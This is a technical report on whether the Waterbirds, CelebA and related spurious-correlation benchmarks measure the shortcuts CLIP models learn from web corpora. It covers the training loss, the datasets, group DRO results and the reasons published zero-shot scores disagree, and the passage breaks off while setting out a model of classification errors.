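# Do Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks test the shortcuts that web-trained CLIP learned?

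## What are CLIP, a spurious correlation and a shortcut?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training computer vision models on images and the text that accompanies them on web pages. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and the name now also covers models that other groups have trained the same way. A user can have a CLIP model sort photographs into categories by typing the categories' names. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation engines and text-to-image generation among the uses of such models.

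Web photographs contain patterns that have little to do with what an object is. Polar bears, for example, mostly appear on snow, and a model that relies on the snow may misname a polar bear on grass. Researchers have mostly measured this weakness in CLIP with Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and CelebA (celebrity faces sorted by hair colour). Both benchmarks come from work on classifiers trained on small, biased datasets. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images, so a bad score on Waterbirds is not necessarily evidence of what it learned from them.

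### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

A CLIP model has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks until an image and its caption get similar vectors.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first trained a model to predict each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted the caption's words without regard to order. They then trained the model only to match captions to images, which made learning about four times more efficient than the baseline.

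One training step begins with a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. OpenAI used $N = 32{,}768$. The encoders produce $N$ image vectors and $N$ caption vectors, and the training code divides each vector by its length. The dot product of an image vector and a caption vector is then their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The batch yields a square table of these numbers, with the $N$ true pairs on the diagonal and more than a billion wrong pairings everywhere else. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

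$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The loss is called symmetric because it averages the two directions. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of $\log 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect one would have a loss near zero.

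The scale $\alpha$, the inverse of the "temperature", controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The model learns $\alpha$ along with its other parameters. OpenAI started it at about 14 and capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

Some later models change only the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced *SigLIP*, which replaces the softmax (the fractions above) with a sigmoid. SigLIP still has two encoders and pulls an image towards its own caption, so this report counts it as a CLIP model.

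CLIP can lower its training loss by using any visible feature that helps it tell an image's caption from 32,767 others, whether or not the feature belongs to an object. For example, snow is a fairly good clue that the caption mentions a polar bear.

### How CLIP classifies an image without training on the task

In zero-shot classification, the user writes one text prompt for each class and the model assigns the image to the class whose prompt has the most similar vector. Take a photograph of a polar bear on snow and two prompts, "A photo of a polar bear." and "A photo of a brown bear." Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries. With three invented ones the arithmetic looks like this:

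- The image encoder returns (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- The normalised vector for the polar bear prompt is (0.45, 0, 0.893). The similarity is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27.
- The normalised vector for the brown bear prompt is (0.25, 0.125, 0.960). The similarity is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.25.
- With $\alpha = 100$, the two scores become 27 and 25. The probability of "polar bear" is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{25})$, about 88%.

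A similarity gap of 0.02 is therefore enough for a confident answer, and anything in the picture that shifts the similarities by a few hundredths can reverse that answer.

Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. They describe each training step as a small classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. Zero-shot classification therefore uses the similarities from pretraining unchanged. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that there is no later, task-specific stage that could correct biases the model absorbed from the web.

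### The web corpora

What a CLIP model learns depends on its training corpus, and these corpora differ a good deal in size, openness and curation (filtering for quality before training).

| Corpus | Image-caption pairs | Open to outsiders? | Main filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's corpus | 400 million | No | Captions had to match one of 500,000 search queries |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | Yes, as image links with captions | Similarity of at least 0.3 under OpenAI's CLIP |
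| LAION-2B | 2.32 billion, English | Yes, as links with captions | Similarity of at least 0.28 under OpenAI's CLIP |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | Yes, as links with captions | Top 30% by CLIP similarity, and likeness to ImageNet photographs |
| DFN-2B | About 2 billion | Yes | Top 15% under a purpose-built filter network |
| DFN-5B | About 5 billion | Release announced only for DFN-2B | The DFN-2B filter on a larger pool |
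| WebLI | 10 billion images, 12 billion texts | No | Varies with the model that trains on it |

OpenAI built its list of 500,000 queries from common words in the English Wikipedia, frequent word pairs, the titles of much-searched articles and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary database. It accepted up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query so that popular subjects would not swamp rare ones. The company released the models but not the data, so nobody outside OpenAI can count, for example, how many of the polar bears in it stand on snow. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the dataset as unreleased and notes that most replications use open datasets.

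The open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) collected images with their alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case an image fails to load. They dropped very short texts and very small files, then used OpenAI's CLIP to measure how well each remaining image matched its text. They discarded every pair with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated this with a slightly lower threshold for English, and the similarity filter removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B. After links to suspected child abuse material were found in LAION-5B, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs (*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image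 Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, 2025).

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, fixed the training code and the computing budget, and compared ways of choosing a subset. Their best subset, DataComp-1B, keeps a pair only if it scores in the top 30% for CLIP similarity and its image also falls into a cluster near some ImageNet training photograph. At equal model size and computing budget, a model trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's data and 73.1% for LAION-2B. The ImageNet criterion presumably helped with that score, and it tilts the dataset towards images that resemble ImageNet photographs.

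In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a small CLIP model solely to filter data. They trained it first on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, which are not public, and then on three standard labelled datasets, including ImageNet. Filtering the DataComp pool with this model produced DFN-2B. DFN-5B comes from a pool of 42 billion images, 30 billion of them from outside DataComp.

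WebLI is Google's corpus, with text in 109 languages, and models trained on it can have seen rather different data. *PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced WebLI and used only the best-scoring tenth for training. SigLIP used the English pairs. *SigLIP 2* (2025) mixed 90% English with 10% other languages, and added a filter to reduce biases in how the data represent sensitive attributes.

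OpenAI's CLIP scored the image-text pairs for LAION and DataComp-1B, and the best DFN filter started from OpenAI's weights. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how, for LAION and DataComp, new open models then trained on the pairs that passed this filtering. If the first model relies on snow to recognize polar bears, a correctly captioned polar bear on grass gets a lower similarity score and is more likely to be removed. The corpus then contains fewer of the photographs that would have reduced the next model's reliance on snow. How often this happens has to be measured, but the filtering means that even an open corpus is not a neutral sample of the web.

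### Correlation in the data, shortcut in the model

A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset in which a cue often appears with a label but does not define it. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 photographs with "polar bear" in the caption show snow, while few photographs of other bears do. Anyone can establish this correlation by counting photographs, without training a model. It is spurious because a polar bear in a zoo in summer is still a polar bear.

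*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) models a spurious correlation with one number, $p$. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the cue $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. At $p = 1/2$ the cue carries no information about the label, and as $p$ approaches 1 it almost determines the label. The training data have some $p$ between 1/2 and 1, and the test data have $p = 1/2$.

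A spurious correlation need not be accidental. Polar bears live on ice, so a model that recognizes them by the ice will usually be right, and will fail only on images where the two don't appear together.

A shortcut is a model's use of such a cue to predict the label. In the worked example above, a polar bear on snow had similarities of 0.27 to "polar bear" and 0.25 to "brown bear". Suppose that the same bear on grass has similarities of 0.25 and 0.26. The model now answers "brown bear" with a probability of about 73%, although only the background has changed. The shortcut is this dependence on the background. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs, where a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised polar bears much more often on snow than on grass.

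A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a model doesn't use as a shortcut. For example, a model may see polar bears only on snow during training and still recognize them by the shape of the head. A model can also bring a shortcut to a dataset that lacks the correlation. If a test set has equal numbers of polar bears on snow and on grass, snow is not a useful cue there, but a model that learned to rely on it elsewhere will still use it. The second case is the normal one for CLIP, which learned its shortcuts before being tested on any benchmark.

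### Four conditions for testing a pretraining shortcut

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual robustness tests target models trained on ImageNet, and so may miss the correlations in CLIP's own training data. Their criticism concerns the first of four conditions a benchmark must meet for its score to show a shortcut learned in pretraining.

1. The correlation exists in the pretraining data. A background that misleads an ImageNet classifier need not go with the same label in LAION. With an open corpus, researchers can search the captions and look at the images. For OpenAI's models and those trained on WebLI they have to argue by analogy from a corpus they can inspect.

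2. The model uses the correlation. The cleanest check changes the cue, leaves the object alone and records whether the similarities move. Comparing natural photographs of bears on snow with natural photographs of bears on grass is weaker evidence, because the two sets probably differ in other ways, such as the distance to the animal or the fence in front of it.

3. The test images break the correlation. The benchmark needs conflicting images, whose cue points to the wrong label. On a polar bear in the snow, a model that knows bears and a model that knows only snow give the same answer. The images should also be new to the model, since a near copy in the corpus with the right caption could let it succeed on that photograph despite the shortcut.

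4. The resulting errors can be told apart from other errors. CLIP gets images wrong for many reasons. Radford and colleagues mention that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and that "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete; a bare class name does not settle which. A wording problem like this lowers accuracy on every background alike, so comparing backgrounds removes most of it. A bear that is small in the frame is harder to deal with. If the photographs on grass tend to show smaller bears, accuracy falls on grass for a reason that has nothing to do with grass.

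## What were Waterbirds and CelebA built to test?

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds and turned CelebA into a hair-colour test to compare two ways of training a classifier. They studied shortcuts that classifiers learn during that training, from labelled pictures in which one cue nearly always goes with the label. The design did not involve web pretraining, and the paper appeared more than a year before CLIP.

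### Birds on new backgrounds

The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with the bird's pixels marked in each. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

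In the Waterbirds training split, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The test split has half of each class on each background, because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable measurement.

### Hair colour and gender

CelebA is an older collection of celebrity portraits with a list of attributes for each face. Sagawa and colleagues used "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the cue. The two were already correlated in the photographs, since about 24% of the women in the training split are blond, compared with about 2% of the men. The researchers kept CelebA's official test split because they could not produce more photographs of blond men the way they had produced more images of waterbirds on land.

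Their paper gives the total and the smallest group for each training split, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists all the groups:

| Group | Training images | Share of training split | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
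| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA differ more than the usual pairing of the benchmarks suggests. In Waterbirds, a classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of the training images right. In CelebA, a classifier that answered "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would get 55% right, less than the 85% it would get by always answering "not blond". Gender therefore can't replace hair colour as a basis for the answer, but a network can learn from it that a man is very unlikely to be blond.

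The CelebA accuracy for blond men is also measured on only 180 test photographs. Each photograph changes the result by more than half a percentage point, and when accuracy is near 50%, the sampling error alone is almost four points.

### The original experiment

The experiment has three steps.

1. Take a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with weights from earlier training. Sagawa and colleagues used the pretrained weights in the torchvision software library. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, use the same kind of network and specify that its weights come from ImageNet.
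2. Train the network further on the biased training split. Under standard settings this took 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA.
3. Measure accuracy separately on each of the four test groups. The lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy.

Researchers usually report average accuracy next to worst-group accuracy, but on Waterbirds the average can hide a high error rate in one group. Because the test split is balanced and the training split isn't, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training split. Waterbirds on land therefore count for 1.2% of the average. If a network gets 40% of them wrong, this average falls by less than half a point, while a plain average over the test images would fall by more than four.

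The ImageNet weights may already contain shortcuts, since ducks in ImageNet presumably float on water too. The experiment doesn't separate these from what the network learns in step 2. But every training method starts from the same weights, so a difference in scores comes from the method.

### Ordinary training and group DRO

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes the average loss over all training images as small as possible. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) makes the average loss of the worst group as small as possible. With $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $i$, $n$ for the number of training images and $n_g$ for the number in group $g$, the two goals are

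$$\text{ERM:}\;\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{group DRO:}\;\min_\theta\,\max_{g}\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

The group sizes explain why ERM leads a network to rely on the background. Suppose that relying on the forest lowers the loss by 0.02 on each of the 3,498 landbirds on land and raises it by 1 on each of the 56 waterbirds on land. The total loss falls by about 70 on the landbirds and rises by 56 on the waterbirds, so ERM training favours relying on the forest. Group DRO doesn't, because the waterbirds on land are now the worst group and their average loss has risen by 1.

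The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It scales each update of the network by the weight of the image's group. Training requires the group label of every image, but at test time the network receives only the image.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
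| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds, best settings found | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one pass through the data | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
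| CelebA, best settings found | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Under standard settings the networks learned to classify nearly every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to correct, but the networks still failed on new images from the rare groups. The paper says group DRO did not improve on ERM, which is true on CelebA, but it reports group DRO 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

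Group DRO did much better when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training after one pass. The same restrictions made ERM worse. After one pass on Waterbirds, ERM averaged 93.8% accuracy but got only 6.7% on its worst group. A simpler remedy, drawing training images equally often from all four groups, reached 88.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 83.3% in CelebA.

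Starting from the same weights and using the same pictures, a ResNet-50 could learn to recognise waterbirds in a forest about nine times out of ten. Ordinary training (ERM) on the biased split didn't achieve this, which is why its score is low. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on that split, so a low score from it on the same test images must have another cause.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for large vision-language models that answer questions about images. They consider a skewed training set useful for testing whether a model picks up a correlation during training, but poorly suited to evaluating a model already trained on the web. Researchers still use Waterbirds with such models. For example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a Waterbirds prompt that tells Qwen3-VL, a pretrained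 vision-language model, to ignore the background and answer "landbird" or "waterbird".

### Related benchmarks

Of the several other datasets used to evaluate CLIP, UrbanCars is the closest to Waterbirds. A network has to tell urban cars from country cars. Each picture has two misleading cues, the background and an extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training split, both cues usually agree with the label. The combinations of label, background and object form eight groups, so researchers can check whether a method that weakens one shortcut strengthens the other.

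Other benchmarks have no artificial training split and look for shortcuts that networks learn from ImageNet itself. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. It also includes images with the objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random one. If accuracy is lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, the network was relying on the background.

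Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, built Salient ImageNet from the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet to resist small malicious changes to images. They picked the five features that best predicted each of the 1,000 classes, and five paid workers judged whether each feature showed part of the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 630 of the 5,000 features were spurious, meaning they did not belong to the object, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. One feature, which probably responds to mountains, is spurious for the classes "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but essential for "valley" and "volcano".

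To test a model, Singla and colleagues add noise to everything outside the object's own features and measure how far accuracy falls. They report that zero-shot CLIP models with transformer image encoders were "highly susceptible to spurious features". The noise will disturb any model that depends on an object's surroundings, whatever data it was trained on. But the 630 features came from an ImageNet network, so they won't include a cue that only CLIP learned, and the test won't identify it.

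Spurious ImageNet, by Neuhaus and colleagues, uses photographs that contain a misleading cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. A classifier that answers "hummingbird" must be relying on something other than the bird. With the polar bears on grass, an error could also occur because the animal is small or half hidden. The cues in Spurious ImageNet are still ones that ImageNet classifiers were found to use.

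ImageNet-A consists of photographs of ImageNet objects that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong. This selection affects any comparison with another model. Suppose that models A and B each misclassify 20% of all photographs, and that their errors are unrelated. On the photographs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, and the scores swap on the photographs that B gets wrong. A good result for CLIP on ImageNet-A is therefore evidence that CLIP doesn't share the ResNet-50's mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how many other mistakes CLIP makes.

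### Label errors

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a paper on telling similar species apart, reports that about 4% of CUB's labels are wrong. Most of these errors probably don't matter for Waterbirds, because a gull mislabeled as another gull species still counts as a waterbird.

A mistake in sorting species into the two classes would do more damage. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) builds a new test from the CUB photographs and labels each of the 200 species "water" or "land". It labels the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee "water". All three are landbirds under the rule that Sagawa and colleagues state, because none is a seabird or waterfowl. The likely cause is a text search for "tern", which is on the list of seabirds and also appears in "eastern" and "western".

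The table is from the new test, and Waterbirds' released files would need to be checked for the same three errors. If Waterbirds has them, the three species would make up roughly 7% of all its waterbirds, since CUB has about 59 photographs per species. A zero-shot model that recognised every bird correctly would then lose about seven percentage points of accuracy on each of the two waterbird groups. A network trained on Waterbirds could lose less, because it would learn from the training labels that towhees count as waterbirds.

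### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Waterbirds and similar benchmarks can rank training methods differently, although their rankings should roughly agree if they all measure how well a method prevents shortcuts. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and it was negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++, a dataset of common objects in different surroundings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on Waterbirds and NICO++, so a ceiling on one of them doesn't explain the disagreement.

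Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark's results must agree most with those of benchmarks where a spurious correlation accounts for the same share of the difficulty.

For the third requirement they needed a measure of that degree. They train the same network twice on the biased split, once with ERM and once with extra weight on images from small groups, and calculate

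$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{images, reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{images, ERM network})}$$

A high $K$ means that the network does much better on the worst group once the training method discourages the shortcut. As expected, $K$ fell when the researchers covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, which makes the cue useless, and rose when they put noise on the birds, which makes the network more likely to rely on the cue.

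| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and higher numbers in the last column are better. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, and ImageNet-9 meets none. The ImageNet-9 result applies only to the version with the original photographs, which Bell and colleagues used. That version has no background labels, so the training methods had to treat each class as a group. They did not test the versions with swapped backgrounds, which are the ones that expose a reliance on the background.

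They also tried using $K$ to choose a method. For each of eight datasets, they found the benchmark with the closest $K$ and took the method that did best on it. This beat choosing by average performance across benchmarks on five of the eight datasets, so it helps somewhat but isn't very reliable.

Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA for a reason that would hold even if its measurements were good. Its gender attribute is an annotator's yes-or-no judgement from a photograph, and they think that building a benchmark on it reinforces views that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Their "firm view" is that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking.

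One of their control experiments used Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with the same group sizes but with streets and farmland in place of water and forest. Its $K$ was also 1.32, so a network trained on the biased split evidently learns an invented link between birds and city streets about as readily as the natural one between waterbirds and water. CLIP can only have links it learned from its web corpus, and there is no obvious reason for web captions to connect gulls with one of the Citybirds settings and warblers with the other. The formula for $K$ also doesn't apply to a zero-shot model, because it compares two networks both trained on the biased split.

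## What does worst-group accuracy measure when CLIP never saw the biased training images?

Zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends on the background, the wording of the prompts, and any general preference the model has for one of the two answers. It doesn't measure what a network learned from the biased training split, because zero-shot CLIP never trains on that split.

### Published zero-shot scores

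Most published scores are for unmodified CLIP, reported as baselines in papers that try to make it less reliant on misleading cues without retraining it. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) removes directions from CLIP's vectors with the help of text written by a language model. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) alters the part of the picture that doesn't show the bird or the hair. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a prompt template for each image. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts CLIP's similarity scores using a small set of labelled photographs. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds with lists of species names in place of "waterbird" and "landbird".

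The backbone in the table is the image encoder. ViT-L/14 is a large vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are smaller and use larger patches. ResNet-50 is an older kind of network, used in the original Waterbirds experiment. Each pair of numbers gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Backbone | Source | Prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA |
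|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Molahasani and colleagues | "A photo of a" and the class name | 36.4 / 89.3 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Wu and Cai | "A photo of a waterbird" or "landbird"; "a celebrity with blond hair" or "dark hair" | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ye and colleagues | One fixed template | 27.6 / 88.6 | 74.0 / 80.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ye and colleagues | Random template, mean of three runs | 39.6 / 92.1 | 80.4 / 82.8 |
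| ViT-L/14 | Ye and colleagues | All 80 templates combined | 33.3 / 93.2 | 75.5 / 82.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | "A photo of a" and the class name | 31.9 / 83.7 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Wu and Cai | As above | 25.8 / 79.8 | |
| ViT-B/16 | Ranasinghe and colleagues | Averaged species names | 70.1 / not given | |
| ViT-B/32 | Wu and Cai | As above | 41.5 / 69.1 | |
| ViT-B/32 | Ye and colleagues | One fixed template | 27.5 / 80.4 | 68.9 / 78.3 |
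| ViT-B/32 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | As above | 41.4 / 68.5 | 78.9 / 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Molahasani and colleagues | As above | 38.3 / 92.8 | 75.8 / 82.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Ye and colleagues | One fixed template | 41.0 / 88.7 | 75.2 / 81.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | As above | 35.4 / 80.6 | 69.7 / 81.6 |

On Waterbirds, papers report worst-group accuracies from 27.6% to 45.3% for the plain ViT-L/14 baseline. Sampling error can't explain this spread, since every paper tests the same 642 waterbirds on land.

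### Why scores for the same backbone disagree

Prompt wording is the cause with the best evidence. When Ye and colleagues changed only the prompt template, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose from 27.6% to 39.6%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried prompts that also name the background, along the lines of "a photo of a waterbird with water background". With these prompts, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.9% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14 but rose from 35.4% to 49.8% for ResNet-50. Ranasinghe and colleagues report that their results "vary substantially" with the choice of prompts.

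Papers also compute average accuracy differently. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training split, while others may average over the test images. For OpenAI's CLIP, Ranasinghe and colleagues report accuracies of 88.3% for waterbirds on water, 70.1% for waterbirds on land, 90.5% for landbirds on water and 99.1% for landbirds on land. The average is 96.1% with the training-split weights and 91.3% over the test images. Many papers measure bias as the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, so the choice of weights can change that measure by about five points for the same model.

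The papers may also use different model weights. Wu and Cai state that they use OpenAI's. The other papers cite OpenAI's work, but open replications share the same backbone names, so "CLIP ViT-L/14" doesn't identify which weights they used.

Some papers probably copy results from earlier papers without measuring them again. Molahasani and colleagues and Wu and Cai give identical CelebA baselines, and several of their comparison rows match to the decimal. For Orth-Proj, an earlier method that edits the text vectors, both papers give an average of 86.4% on Waterbirds, but the worst group is 45.3% in one and 61.4% in the other. Wu and Cai also give 45.3% as the score of unmodified CLIP, so a copying error seems likely. Another earlier method, TIE*, shifts each image's vector to cancel the background it seems to show. With ViT-L/14 it gets 39.1% in the tests by Ye and colleagues and 61.6% in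 those by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. That 22-point difference is larger than many of the improvements that these papers report.

### What can lower the worst-group accuracy

The benchmark was designed to catch errors caused by the background. Wu and Cai tested for these by masking the background and leaving only the bird. The worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, so the background does some harm. But the model still got 43.5% of the worst group wrong, compared with 54.7% before, so about four fifths of the errors remained. Some of these may occur because a bird on a blank field is an unusual picture. When the background was filled with random noise, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% in one version and 64.3% in another, though neither contained any land or water.

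They also passed the background alone through the image encoder. Across 1,500 images from each benchmark, the difference between the background's similarity to the two prompts correlated with the same difference for the whole image. This is good evidence that CLIP uses the background, but only if the images came from the balanced test split. In the training split, waterbirds mostly appear on water backgrounds, so even a model that used only the bird would show the correlation.

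The class names may also be a cause, because "waterbird" contains "water" and "landbird" contains "land". Someone who knew no ornithology could reasonably match a photograph of a warbler over a lake to "waterbird". Molahasani and colleagues tested CLIP on written descriptions of birds in various places instead of photographs, although they use the results to argue that text and images share the same biases. CLIP classified 100% and 96.8% of the descriptions correctly in the two classes when the place suited the bird, and 33.1% and 41.9% when it didn't. No image was involved, so the link between the place and the class name already exists in the text encoder. The result doesn't show whether CLIP learned to associate gulls with lakes or whether the link arises because "lake" and "waterbird" are both about water.

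A prompt can also be a poor match for the species it covers. "Waterbird" has to cover albatrosses, puffins, mallards and grebes, but web captions more often use the species' name or just "bird". Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that the template's phrasing made little difference to a variant of their method, while more specific object names consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

The same problem affects CelebA. Wu and Cai use "blond hair" and "dark hair" in their prompts, but the benchmark's second class is everyone who isn't blond, and grey-haired and bald people fit neither prompt well.

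Worst-group accuracy can be low even where a shortcut is an unlikely cause. Ye and colleagues also test VLCS, which contains birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four photo collections. Each group is one type of object from one collection, and ViT-L/14 scores 4.1% on the worst group. CLIP seems unlikely to have learned from the web to misname an object because the photograph belongs to a particular research collection. Crowded scenes with several nameable objects, or differences in labelling, would be simpler explanations.

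The last cause is an offset, meaning the model favours one class whatever the image shows. One text vector may lie closer to photographs of birds in general. In the worked example of zero-shot classification, a similarity gap of 0.02 was enough for a confident answer, so a small constant advantage for one prompt can make the model misclassify many images of the other class.

On CelebA, zero-shot CLIP's predictions are offset toward "blond". Ye and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% and an average of 80.5% for ViT-L/14, so no group has more than 26% errors. Only 13% of the test photographs show blond people, so errors on them account for at most about 3.5 of the 19.5 points of error in the average. The other 16 points must come from people who aren't blond, which means CLIP called at least 18% of them blond. Always answering "not blond" would give a higher average, 86.7%. Blond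 men, the rare group in CelebA's training set, therefore may not be the worst group for zero-shot CLIP.

### Separating the background from the offset

A small model of the errors makes it easier to see which of these causes a set of scores supports. Write the margin of an image, the amount by which the right answer beats the wrong one, as

$$m = a + b\,k + c\,w + \text{noise}$$

Here $k$ is +1 if the background agrees with the label and −1 if it conflicts, and $w$ is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The object effect $a$ is how well the model recognises the bird, the background effect $b$ is how much the scene helps or hurts, and the offset $c$ is positive if the model favours "waterbird" and negative if it favours "landbird". The noise represents differences between individual photographs and is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The model is correct when $m$ is above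 zero, so a group's accuracy is $\Phi$ of its mean margin, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

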